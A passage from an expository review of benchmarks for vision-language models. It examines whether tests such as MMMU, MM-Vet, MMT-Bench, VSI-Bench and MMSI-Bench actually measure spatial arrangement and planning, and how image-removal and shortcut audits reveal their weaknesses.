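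These results don't isolate spatial ability, because questions with geometric shapes also tend to need mathematics. In one, two parallel chords of a circle cut off arcs of 104 and 168 degrees, and the student has to find one of the two equal arcs between them. The answer is (360 − 104 − 168) ÷ 2, or 44 degrees. GPT-4V mistook the measure of an arc for the measure of an angle, which the annotators classed as a misreading of the text. Maps are as spatial as blueprints, but GPT-4V scored 61.8% on them, perhaps because general knowledge of a region helps a lot.

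### What the human comparison means

For comparison, 90 college seniors, three for each subject, took the validation questions. They could consult their textbooks but not search the internet. Yue and colleagues reported scores of 76.2% for the weakest students, 82.6% for the middle group and 88.6% for the best. Each student answered only the 30 questions in their own subject, so the 88.6% combines the work of people from 30 fields.

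One proposed definition of expert-level artificial general intelligence is a system that reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults in a broad range of tasks. Yue and colleagues wrote that a strong MMMU score should be necessary for such a system but is not sufficient, because MMMU scores don't map directly to that percentile and the system would also have to handle tasks other than college exams.

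MMMU is a necessary test of broad expert knowledge, but not a sufficient one. A low score counts against the claim that a model has such knowledge, but a high score does not establish it. For spatial planning, MMMU is not even a necessary test, because a robot could arrange the dishes in a cupboard perfectly without knowing anything about Émile Durkheim, the subject of one of the sociology questions.

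### MMMU-Pro

Some MMMU questions, such as the surveying and cup questions, can be answered without the image. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, *MMMU-Pro*, in three steps.

They first gave the questions, without images, to four text-only language models. Each model tried each question ten times and counted as able to answer it if it was right more than five times. They removed every question that at least three of the models could answer, then drew 1,800 of the rest at random, 60 per subject.

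One question asks the student to label the five stages in a figure of a virus infecting a bacterium. The correct option just lists the stages in their standard order from A to E, although the question looks as spatial as the heart question. A text-only model chose that option, and its output included a note that it could not see the image.

The next step was to raise the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o generated new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results in two rounds. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that were only weakly connected to their images, which left 1,730. Annotators then made a second version of each question as a screenshot or photo, with the text inside the image. A model's MMMU-Pro score is the average of its accuracy on the two versions.

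The table shows what each step did to the scores of four models in 2024.

| Model | MMMU validation set | Filtered questions, original options | Up to ten options | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August) | 65.8% | 60.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
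| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

GPT-4o scored about 52% on MMMU-Pro, 17 points below its MMMU score. The extra answer options caused the largest part of that drop, 10.7 points, partly by making lucky guesses less likely. If GPT-4o knew the answers to a fixed share of the questions and guessed the rest, its score of 64.7% before the options were added would mean that it knew about 53%, and it would score about 59% with them. It actually scored 54%, so the new options probably also drew it away from answers it had been getting right. Yue and colleagues observed that models often pick the closest option rather than arrive at a definite answer.

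The screenshots seem to add a spatial demand, since a model has to find the question, the options and the figure on one page. Reading the text was not the main difficulty for the stronger models. GPT-4o transcribed it with 92.3% accuracy, and telling it to transcribe the question before answering raised its score only from 49.4% to 49.7%. When Yue and colleagues analyzed 60 of GPT-4o's errors on screenshots, they attributed 46% to reasoning, compared with 26% in the earlier analysis of GPT-4V. In one case, the model set up the objective and constraints of an optimization problem correctly and then misread the region of allowed solutions in the figure. That problem requires using a figure to make a choice under constraints, but it doesn't require planning a series of actions.

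MMMU-Pro scores are therefore better evidence than MMMU scores that a model uses the images. Every MMMU-Pro item comes from MMMU, so the test adds no new spatial or planning questions. Yue and colleagues noted that statistical shortcuts may remain and that the test covers only fixed subjects and question formats. They estimated human scores on MMMU-Pro from the original student answers, without new testing, and put the best experts at 85.4%.

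### Frontier scores and developers' use of them

MMMU quickly became a standard test that developers report when they release a model. The June 2024 revision of the MMMU paper includes validation scores from developers' own reports: 59.4% for Claude 3 Opus, 62.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 69.1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was 19.5 points below the best human experts.

The paper gives only an overall validation score for each of these three models. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which scored 59.4% overall, also has scores by discipline. It scored 78.3% on humanities and social science and 47.1% on technology and engineering. The overall score doesn't show this 31-point gap, which would matter to someone who wants help with machine parts. Even the scores by discipline don't separate questions about blueprints from questions about tables of measurements.

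Newer models are much stronger than those of 2024. In their survey, accepted by a journal in December 2025, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj described a "rapid saturation of reasoning benchmarks by models such as Gemini 3 Pro". An item is saturated when nearly all current models answer it correctly, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

Two problems get worse as scores approach the maximum. First, errors in the answer key make up a growing share of the questions that models still get wrong. At least three of the cases printed in the MMMU appendix contradict themselves. In one chemistry case, GPT-4V's answer matches the printed correct answer, but the annotators explain why it is wrong. Second, models may have been trained on the questions. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that many items in such benchmarks come from exams, textbooks and widely available web pages, and that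 developers train models on vast amounts of web data that outsiders can't inspect. The students who collected MMMU's questions tried to avoid those with answers right beside them, but this may not stop a model from learning them.

A very high score would still be some evidence of spatial ability. A model that scores 95% on the test set misses 525 questions. Even if all of those had diagrams, the model would correctly answer more than 83% of the diagram questions, which is hard to do without reading positions in at least some of the diagrams. But the 525 misses could include every question with a geometric shape or a technical blueprint, because there are at most 498 of those.

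## Broad benchmarks that include spatial awareness or planning

Some broad benchmarks other than MME, SEED-Bench and MMMU come closer to testing the abilities that Wu and colleagues found missing. MM-Vet includes spatial awareness as one of six core capabilities. MMBench reports separate scores for spatial relations and for prediction. MMT-Bench, which appeared three months before VSP, has navigation questions, and its abstract lists planning among the skills it requires.

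### Spatial awareness in MM-Vet

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that realistic tasks need several abilities at once. The six it tests are recognition, knowledge, reading text in images, spatial awareness, language generation and math. Spatial awareness means understanding space in general, including the relative positions of objects and text. The paper's example is a shopper who finds an unfamiliar grocery store by knowing that it is opposite a stadium and beside a cinema.

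The benchmark is small, with 218 questions about 200 images. Yu and colleagues labeled each question with the capabilities it requires, which produced 16 combinations. Nine of them include spatial awareness, always with at least one other capability.

The number of questions for each combination of skills can be worked out from the published scores. For example, weaker models scored 7.1%, 14.3% or 21.4% on questions that need text reading, spatial awareness and math. These scores are one, two and three fourteenths, so there must be 14 such questions. The same reasoning for the other combinations gives a total of 75 questions that involve spatial awareness, or 34% of the benchmark. Averaging GPT-4V's scores on the nine combinations, weighted by these counts, gives 69.4%, which matches the spatial score that Yu and colleagues published.

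MM-Vet's 75 spatial questions make up about 34% of the benchmark, ten times the share of spatial relation questions in SEED-Bench. A model that got all 75 wrong could score at most 66%, so a severe spatial weakness would show in its overall score.

Most of the printed questions are about pairwise relations, such as what is to the right of the shampoo, or what is to the left of the laptop on the right-hand desk. One question asks which car is in parking spot 33. The spot is empty, but GPT-4V answered that the blue car was there. Other questions are less clearly spatial. One asks for a 150-word summary of a table about underground railways, which presumably counts because the model has to match rows to columns. None of the printed questions asks for a plan or for the outcome of a series of actions. These examples fit Wu and colleagues' classification of MM-Vet as covering spatial relations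 but not planning.

MM-Vet's spatial score also depends heavily on reading. By the same count, 61 of the 75 questions require the model to read text in the image. When Yu and colleagues ran one version of GPT-4V at a higher level of image detail, its spatial score rose from 58.4% to 76.8%. On the 12 questions that need only recognition and spatial awareness, it scored 75.0% at both levels. The improvement came mostly from questions with text, so clearer text probably explains it better than improved spatial awareness.

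Models answer MM-Vet's questions in their own words, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference. On 138 questions with objective answers, its grades differed from human grades by 0.042 on average. A planning question could fit this format, but GPT-4 would compare the proposed route with the reference answer instead of checking whether the route works. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) added a seventh capability, understanding sequences of mixed images and text, but did not add planning.

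### MMBench and the order of the options

*MMBench* (2023) contains over 3,000 multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities, including object localization, spatial relationship and future prediction. If the abilities were equal in size, each would have about 150 questions, or 5% of the total. Localization questions concern single objects, and spatial relationship questions concern pairs. Future prediction, like SEED-Bench's action prediction, requires the model to say what will happen, not what to do to reach a goal.

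Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that separate scores for each ability can show trade-offs that a single score hides. They report overall scores of 84.8% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and note that precise spatial relationships remained hard for many open models. If the 20 abilities have the same number of questions, a model could score 85% overall and still fail every question in three of them.

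MMBench guards against lucky guesses with a method called CircularEval. The model gets the same question several times with the options in a different order, and it earns credit only if it is right every time. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question passes once in 256 tries instead of once in four. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj report that this method typically lowers scores by 10–20%, so models had been benefiting from guesses or from habits such as favoring a certain letter.

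Rotating the answer options in a planning question would remove much of the luck. But a model that can check four routes in one order can check them in any order, so it would still only have to choose a plan, not produce one.

### Navigation in MMT-Bench

Ying, Meng and colleagues (2024) designed *MMT-Bench* to cover far more tasks than earlier benchmarks. They wrote that MME, SEED-Bench and MMBench cover few tasks and test "rudimentary capabilities", and that MMMU is limited to questions about scientific diagrams. MMT-Bench has 31,325 multiple-choice questions in 162 subtasks. Nearly all subtasks have at most 200 questions, and each question has up to eight options.

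The planning claim is based mainly on five subtasks with 200 questions each. One tests navigation on synthetic images and is listed under "embodied AI" (AI that acts through a body or robot). The other four are about operating apps and websites from screenshots. Ying and colleagues labeled every subtask with the capabilities it tests. They labeled navigation "visual reasoning" and "expert knowledge utilization", and the screenshot subtasks "visual reasoning" and "visual localization". The abstract mentions planning, but these labels do not include it.

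The table places the subtasks closest to arrangement and planning on the four levels. These placements are judgments based on the subtasks' names, labels and sample questions.

| Subtask | Questions | Highest level it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection (nine subtasks) | 1,690 | single object |
| Scene graph recognition | 200 | pairwise relation |
| Jigsaw puzzle solving | 200 | whole arrangement |
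| Temporal anticipation | 200 | none of the four |
| Navigation | 200 | action consequence |
| Operating apps and websites (four subtasks) | 800 | action consequence |

The jigsaw questions require a whole arrangement, which no category in MME or SEED-Bench does. Temporal anticipation has the same problem as SEED-Bench's action prediction. For example, one question asks what a person in a video will do next with some medicine, and the options include eating it and throwing it away. Judging by their labels, the benchmark's driving questions test counting vehicles and reading signs and lights, not choosing a maneuver.

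Ying and colleagues tested 30 models. InternVL-Chat had the highest overall score, 63.4%. GPT-4V scored 62.0% and GeminiProVision 61.6%. These are 2024 models, and current ones are much stronger. The 30 models averaged 31.4% on the screenshot subtasks. Navigation is one of nine subtasks in a group that averaged 61.2%, but most of the others are about describing images, so this average is a poor measure of navigation itself.

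Ying and colleagues grouped the subtasks by training one model briefly on each and comparing how its weights changed. Training on navigation changed the weights in much the same way as training on image captions did. This might mean that the navigation questions depend more on describing a scene than on working out a route. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single model and the similarity could reflect how the questions are worded.

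The printed navigation example is no clearer. InternVL-Chat, GPT-4V and GeminiProVision all got it wrong, but the annotators attributed each error to a failure to follow instructions, so the example doesn't show whether the models can plan a route.

Ying and colleagues built MMT-Bench by searching for public datasets for each subtask and turning the samples into multiple-choice questions with hand-written rules or ChatGPT. This format limits what the benchmark can show about planning. Robotics researchers often test navigation by letting an agent move through a simulated building and checking where it ends up. A model answering multiple-choice questions doesn't move or have to recover from a wrong turn.

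### Choosing a plan and producing one

The VSP maze described earlier has a hole to the right of the start and another in the bottom left corner. A multiple-choice question about it might offer four routes: one that begins by moving right, one that begins with three moves down, one with only five moves, and the correct one, which is down, right, right, down, down, right. A model can reject the first two because they run into the holes, and the third by counting, because the goal is six moves away. It can therefore find the correct answer by elimination, without searching for a route or tracing the one it chose.

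Partial knowledge also helps. A model that notices only the first hole has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and noticing both raises the chance to one in two. Better wrong options would make elimination harder, for instance if every route had six moves and the wrong ones failed only near the end. The model would then have to trace the routes, as in a test of action consequence.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with the Views*, measured how much difference this makes. They made three tasks from each of 530 pairs of views of real indoor scenes. The first tests whether a model can predict the result of actions, by giving it a starting view and a series of camera moves and having it pick the resulting view from four options. The second looks like planning but is multiple choice, since the model gets both views and picks from four options the series of moves that connects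 them. In the third, the model has to choose the moves itself, with up to ten turns, and then state where the camera was for the target view.

| Model | Pick the resulting view | Pick the moves | Find the target view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 53.2% | 50.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.9% | 49.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.8% | 35.7% | 4.3% |
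| Random answers | 23.3% | 25.7% | 0.8% |

Guessing explains over half of the difference between the last two tasks. If GPT-5.4 Pro worked out the right moves for some pairs and guessed at random among the four options for the rest, its score of 50.6% would mean that it worked out about 34% of the pairs. The same correction gives about 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Qwen3.5-397B. Each figure is still 10 to 14 points above the model's score when it had to find the target itself.

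The format alone may not explain the rest of the gap. The third task is demanding because it requires a position within half a meter and an angle within 30 degrees, though seeing a new view after each turn should help the model. Over 90% of the successful runs succeeded only after the target had come into view, so models were mostly searching for the target rather than planning a path to it. Even an interactive test can therefore overstate planning ability.

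The same three models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had the top three scores both when picking the moves in a multiple-choice question and in the harder task of finding the target. Multiple-choice planning questions can therefore help to rank models, even though their scores are a poor estimate of how often a model would succeed on its own.

Low scores on multiple-choice planning questions are easier to interpret than high ones, because a model that can't pick a valid sequence of actions from a list of options is unlikely to produce one reliably. In *CoSPlan* (2025), a multiple-choice planning test, Qwen2 scored close to random guessing on tasks about moving blocks. But checking several long sequences can itself be hard. *CoSPlan* notes that the options add complexity, and models did much better when given text descriptions of the scenes.

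*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) reports that two models did poorly on all three of the study's benchmarks when they had to write out plans directly. They did much better when they only translated the scene and goal into a formal language and left the planning to a separate program. Such models could therefore do well on a question about where the blocks are, even though they can't plan how to move them.

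### What MMT-Bench changes about the charge

MMT-Bench is a counterexample to the claim that no broad benchmark touches on planning. It has navigation questions and predates VSP, and Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison table. It doesn't contradict their actual wording, that benchmarks "often overlook" these abilities. It also doesn't contradict the narrower claim that broad benchmarks don't require a model to produce a plan, which holds at least for MMT-Bench and the others examined so far.

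MMT-Bench also has little planning material. The questions closest to planning are the 1,000 in navigation and the four screenshot subtasks, about 3% of the total. Getting all of them wrong instead of right would lower a model's overall score by at most about 3 points.

The overall score was a poor guide to the screenshot subtasks in particular. Ying and colleagues compared the 30 models' overall ranking with their ranking on these four subtasks and found a Kendall's tau of 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Leaving ties aside, the model with the higher overall score did better on the screenshot subtasks in only about 56% of pairs. Some of this may be noise, since many models scored so low that luck could have decided their order.

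## Tests with the image removed

A student can answer MMMU's question about the paper cup without looking at the picture. A correct answer to an item like this isn't evidence that a model read the arrangement in the image, even if the image looks spatial. Researchers find such items by giving a model the questions and answer options without the images. The share of questions it still answers correctly is its text-only accuracy.

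A model can answer correctly without the image for several reasons. *DatBench* (2026), an audit of 33 datasets, gives examples of three. A model may already know the answer, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through. It may choose the most likely answer, such as white for the color of a toilet. Or the question may contain all the information needed, such as one that asks how often Mary writes the digit 2 when she writes the numbers from 1 to 30. A model may also have seen the question and its answer in training, or it may guess correctly by chance.

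### MME, SEED-Bench and MMMU

MME does well on this check. *Cambrian-1* (2024), a study of how to build vision-language models, reports that models without the image scored notably worse than random guessing on MME's perception questions. This is probably because the questions are paired, so a model that always answers yes scores lower than one that guesses at random. A model therefore needs the photographs to score well on position, unless it has memorized the answers.

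*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) compares scores with and without images on the other two benchmarks. The table shows scores for five of the models it tested on SEED-Bench's image questions and MMMU's validation set.

| Model, 2024 | SEED-Bench, no image | SEED-Bench, image | MMMU, no image | MMMU, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 28.4% | 71.6% | 45.1% | 53.6% |
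| GeminiPro-Vision | 27.9% | 64.3% | 39.4% | 44.4% |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.2 | 40.5% | 75.4% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 41.0% | 68.1% | 37.3% | 43.2% |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 39.9% | 71.1% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 24.3% | | 22.1% | |

Removing the image lowered scores by 27 to 43 points on SEED-Bench and by 1 to 9 points on MMMU. Models can still answer some SEED-Bench questions without the image, since three of those tested scored about 40% that way. Li and colleagues had removed only the questions that all three of their language models could answer from the text. The 40% covers all nine image dimensions, so scores on the spatial relation questions could be higher or lower.

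In the original MMMU paper, Yue and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the questions without the images. It scored 33.8% on the test set, about 10 points above random guessing. It did best on humanities and social science, with 53.0%. The published scores imply about 28% on technology and engineering, where random guessing would score 24.8%. Those questions, which include trusses and blueprints, were therefore among the hardest for GPT-4 to answer from text. GPT-4V, given the images, got 41.7% of them right.

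### MMGist's audit

Text-only accuracy on MMMU has risen a lot since then. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro but not MME or SEED-Bench. It gave only the question text to five lightweight models from different developers, among them GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected eight answers per item from each. On MMMU, 51.2% of the answers were correct.

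Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's 2023 score implies that it knew about 13% of MMMU's answers from the text alone, and the newer five-model average implies more than 35%. The comparison is rough because it sets one model against an average, and the two studies may have used different items. Some of the rise could also come from models having seen MMMU's questions in training.

Yuan and colleagues then removed the 9,465 items (40.7%) with a text-only accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no items. Eight answers per model protect against lucky guesses only if a model's guesses vary. If each of the five models gave the same guess all eight times, at least three of them would be right by chance on about 10% of four-option items.

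An item counted as saturated if 12 models, from lightweight to flagship, averaged above 90% accuracy on it when given the image. Of the 23,250 items, 49.7% were saturated. The numbers at each stage imply that about 6,600 of these were also among the 9,465 that models could answer from text. High accuracy on a saturated item that does need its image is still good evidence that current models have the skill it tests.

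The last step removed 1,569 items with wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring, leaving 7,262 items, or 31.2% of the pool. The filtering as a whole kept 96.0% of the items in ZeroBench, a deliberately difficult visual test, and 15.7% of those in MMMU. The 84.3% of MMMU items removed include saturated and faulty items as well as those answerable without images.

The filtering lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 points but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation between their scores on the full pool and the filtered set was 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell furthest, from 18th to 22nd place.

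### Text patterns in tests of spatial ability

A benchmark about space can have shortcuts too, and a simple test without images may miss them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter check in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, and scored it on the fifth, still without images. They repeated this until each part had been held out once. Any gain over the untrained model comes from patterns that the questions share.

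For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gave to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, it depends on how close the model's answer was to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (layout of rooms in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position, depth and distance) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
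| MMStar (filtered to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two spatial tests, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, had the largest gains. Most of their questions come from templates, and the answers follow clear patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases in 0 of 42. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate the size of one it hasn't seen.

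Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on MMMU's text, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images, even though Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. They concluded that models succeed on MMMU without images mostly by using knowledge they already have.

The gains in the table measure what a model could exploit by training on the test's answers. Ordinary models don't train on those answers, but they can learn the same patterns from other data. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that they generated from VSI-Bench's templates using other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The first number alone could give the impression that the model had become much better at understanding rooms.

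They also made a smaller version of VSI-Bench, using hand-written rules to remove 2,768 of its 5,130 questions. On this version, the trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged. The rules removed 80 of the 194 questions about planning a route.

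Some gains on VSI-Bench do not come from shortcuts. *SpatialDuet* (2026) describes a system that sends each question to one of two specialized models. The system beat the comparison model by about 7 points on the full test, and by about as much on 1,160 questions from the reduced version.

Planning tests that use templates need the same check. If every maze in a test started in the top left corner and ended in the bottom right, a model could learn this and answer with three downs and three rights in a random order. On the VSP maze described earlier, this strategy would succeed 45% of the time without the model locating any holes, far more often than random moves would.

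Some newer tests include controls of this kind. *CausalSpatial* (2026), a test of what happens when objects in a scene move, reports that models given only the answer options, or only a general description of the question type, chose "Not Sure" 65–97% of the time. This rules out the possibility that models already use an easy shortcut, but it doesn't show what they could learn from the test's patterns.

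### Luck, refusals and the MMStar audit

Text-only accuracy depends on the prompt. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 Turbo got 10.1% of SEED-Bench's image questions right without the images, far below the 24.3% expected from guessing, probably because it often refused to answer. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 26.8%. In *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 did better when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess. Models often described the absent image in detail and answered from the description.

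Asadi and colleagues tested three models on MMMU-Pro without the images and without telling the models that the images were missing. MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed the questions that text-only models could answer in 2024. Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models answered correctly without the image, which left only 428 of 1,730 questions.

| Model | All questions, image | All questions, no image | Remaining 428, image |
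|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |

The right-hand column is good evidence that the models use images, because they answered about 70% of the questions that none of them could answer without one. The removal of 75% of the questions is harder to interpret, because random guessing on MMMU-Pro succeeds about 12.8% of the time. If all three models guessed once on every question, they would remove about a third of the questions by luck.

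One spatial question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, is whether the person in a rowboat passed in front of or behind another boat. Without the image, a model correctly answered "behind" on its first try, then gave the wrong answer on the next two. Across 522 tasks, the model passed 67 at least once in three tries but only 4 all three times. A researcher who ran the test once could easily have mistaken some of these lucky answers for a flaw in the questions.

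Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how much luck and arithmetic can contribute. They audited MMStar, a benchmark designed so that models would need the images. Its designers started with 22,401 questions, kept those that at most two of eight language models could answer from text, and chose 1,500 of them by hand. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), 424 of the 1,500 came from SEED-Bench and 100 from MMMU.

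Degtiarev and colleagues ran three small models on MMStar with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the same number of models were right in both runs, so the image brought no gain. They then shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times to break any link between a question and its answers. After shuffling, an average of 17.0% of questions still showed no gain, only 3.2 points below the original figure.

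On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image, probably because the questions were too hard for them. All three were right without the image on only 26. The raw share also depended on which models were included, rising to 34.4% without GPT-5-nano. The excess varied less, between 3.2 and 7.7 points.

The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), and there was none in coarse perception, such as recognizing an image's style or topic. This fits the idea that models answer from knowledge instead of the image in some subjects, although Degtiarev and colleagues did not test that explanation. The method doesn't transfer easily to MME, which uses yes-or-no questions. On a different set of yes-or-no questions, it was no better than chance at finding those designed to depend on the image.

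These results don't invalidate the MMGist figures. Yuan and colleagues measured correct answers rather than equal scores, and a text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU is far above what guessing could produce. But neither their 40.7% nor the 75% from Asadi and colleagues comes with an estimate of how many questions the same procedure would remove by chance.

### Needing the image and needing its layout

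A question can pass all of these filters without testing spatial ability. A model needs the table to answer that a company's retained earnings were $4,200, but it only has to find one number. MMStar still includes questions about the emotion in an image and about famous people. Removing the image can show that an item is not evidence of spatial ability, but someone still has to read the items that pass to see what they require.

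Image removal is more informative when the task is spatial. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a task in which models count the blocks in a three-dimensional structure. Scores rose when the models were given answer options, and a run without images showed that a large improvement could occur without counting the blocks. The paper distinguishes this from tests that replace the image with a written description. Those test whether a model can reason about a layout described to it, which could be useful to know about a planner, but they don't show whether it could have guessed the answer.

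Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to test knowledge and reasoning as well as perception, so it is unfair to treat every question that can be answered without the image as a defect. A student who knows the stages of a viral infection deserves some credit for that on a biology exam. Removing all such questions would make MMMU a narrower test. They become a problem only when someone uses the total score to claim that a model understands the images.

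The heart question combines both skills. Without the drawing, even a model that knows the physiology would be right only about a quarter of the time. The question would therefore probably pass MMGist's text-only filter, even though such a model only has to find one chamber in the drawing to answer it.

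## Tests built for spatial arrangement

Researchers have built tests in which the layout itself is the subject, and these cover much more than left and right.

The photograph in the MME example shows a motorcycle next to a bus. A model can tell from the flat picture whether the motorcycle is to the left of the bus. Other questions about the photograph could test depth (which of the two is nearer to the camera), distance (how many meters apart they are) and orientation (which way the bus points). If the bus points toward the camera, a motorcycle on the left of the picture is on the driver's right, so describing the scene from the driver's seat requires a change of viewpoint. With a second photograph from across the street, a model would also have to match the two pictures and combine what they show. Psychologists' tests of spatial ability include mental rotation as well, which means recognizing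 a rotated shape.

### Rooms on video

VSI-Bench, in which Brown and colleagues found strong text patterns, tests memory of a room's layout from a video. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Thinking in Space*. It has more than 5,000 questions in eight tasks, based on 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from three public collections of indoor scans that include 3D data and object labels, so Yang and colleagues could generate most of the questions and answers from templates. People then checked them.

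Three of the tasks involve measuring the size of an object, the size of a room or the distance between two objects. One published example is "What is the distance between the keyboard and the TV, in meters?" Four tasks are about the layout of the room: counting objects, finding which object is closest to another, judging direction and completing a route. The route task belongs with the tests of planning. The last task is about the order in which objects appear in the video.

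In a direction question, the model has to imagine standing at one object and facing another, then say where a third object is. Someone at the door facing the window might have the sofa on their left, even if the sofa was on the right of every frame that showed it. These questions combine position, orientation and a change of viewpoint. *Spatial457* (2025), which uses computer-generated scenes, also has questions that combine an object's position with its orientation.

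VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers. The score is the share of ten limits, from 5% to 50%, that the relative error falls below. If a keyboard is 4 m from the TV and the model answers 4.9 m, the error is 22.5%. That is below six of the ten limits, so the answer scores 60%.

Yang and colleagues gave people 400 of the questions, 50 per task. The participants averaged 79%, 33 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of 15 models in 2024. They scored 94% to 100% on the five tasks that don't involve measurement, so they averaged only about 45% to 55% on the three that do. A model with perfect scores on those three could therefore match the human average with only two thirds of the credit on the other five.

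Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to place the objects from a video on a ten-by-ten grid, which comes close to testing the whole arrangement directly. The distance between neighboring objects on its map was correct to within one square 64% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply for objects farther apart. They concluded that the model had formed a series of local maps instead of one map of the room.

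Drawing a map first raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 56% on questions about which object is closest. It scored 66% with a correct map on the same grid and 78% with one on a finer grid. These scores are consistent with a set of 50 questions, so the first gain may amount to five questions. But the results suggest that the model built poor maps and also made mistakes when it had a good one.

### Errors in VSI-Bench and a rebuilt version

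*ReVSI* (2026) describes two faults in VSI-Bench besides its text patterns. The scans sometimes missed objects that are visible in the video, or gave them the wrong size, so some of the official answers are wrong. Models also usually receive a small sample of frames, which may not show the object in question.

ReVSI, a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, keeps seven of its eight tasks. Its designers relabeled the objects in 381 scenes by hand and wrote questions that a model can answer from the frames it receives. They also tried to balance the answers. Always answering "2" earns 62% on VSI-Bench's counting questions, and always giving the most common answer still earns 52% on ReVSI's, so the counting task remains fairly easy to exploit.

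The new questions changed the ranking of models. Cambrian-S-7B, a small model trained specially on spatial questions, beat GPT-5.2 by 18 points on the seven shared tasks of VSI-Bench. On ReVSI it scored 49.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 50.9%. *ReVSI* attributes such drops partly to the training data, because most specialized models learn from questions made the same way as VSI-Bench's.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers removed every frame that showed a particular object and asked how many of that object there were, so the correct answer was always zero. People were right every time, GPT-5.2 was right 74% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62%. None of the six specialized models scored above 8.1%. No counting question in VSI-Bench has an answer below 2, so these models may have learned that zero is not a possible answer. A specialized model's high VSI-Bench score is therefore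 weak evidence that the model has worked out the layout of a room.

### Several photographs of one scene

Every question in *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires more than one image to answer. Six researchers in 3D vision spent more than 300 hours looking through over 120,000 images and writing 1,000 four-option questions by hand. The images show indoor scenes, streets, robots at work and everyday activities. Three separate reviewers removed questions that were ambiguous or that people could answer from one image or from common sense.

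Six of the eleven categories cover the relation between two things, each of which can be the camera, an object or a region such as a kitchen. Two cover attributes, such as length or shape, and two cover the motion of the camera or an object. These ten categories use two images per question. The last category, multi-step reasoning, combines the others and uses up to ten images.

A question about the camera and a region might show two photographs taken from different corners of an apartment, with the kitchen visible only in the first. The model would have to say where the kitchen is relative to the second camera. It would need to find something that appears in both photographs, work out how the camera moved, and use that to locate the kitchen. A model that only judges left and right within each photograph would fail.

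People averaged 97%. GPT-5, the best of 37 models in 2025, scored 41.9%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 30.7%. GPT-4o without the images scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the questions depend on the images. Model size made little difference, as the version of InternVL3 with 78 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored only 1.5 points higher than the version with one billion.

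### Aptitude tests

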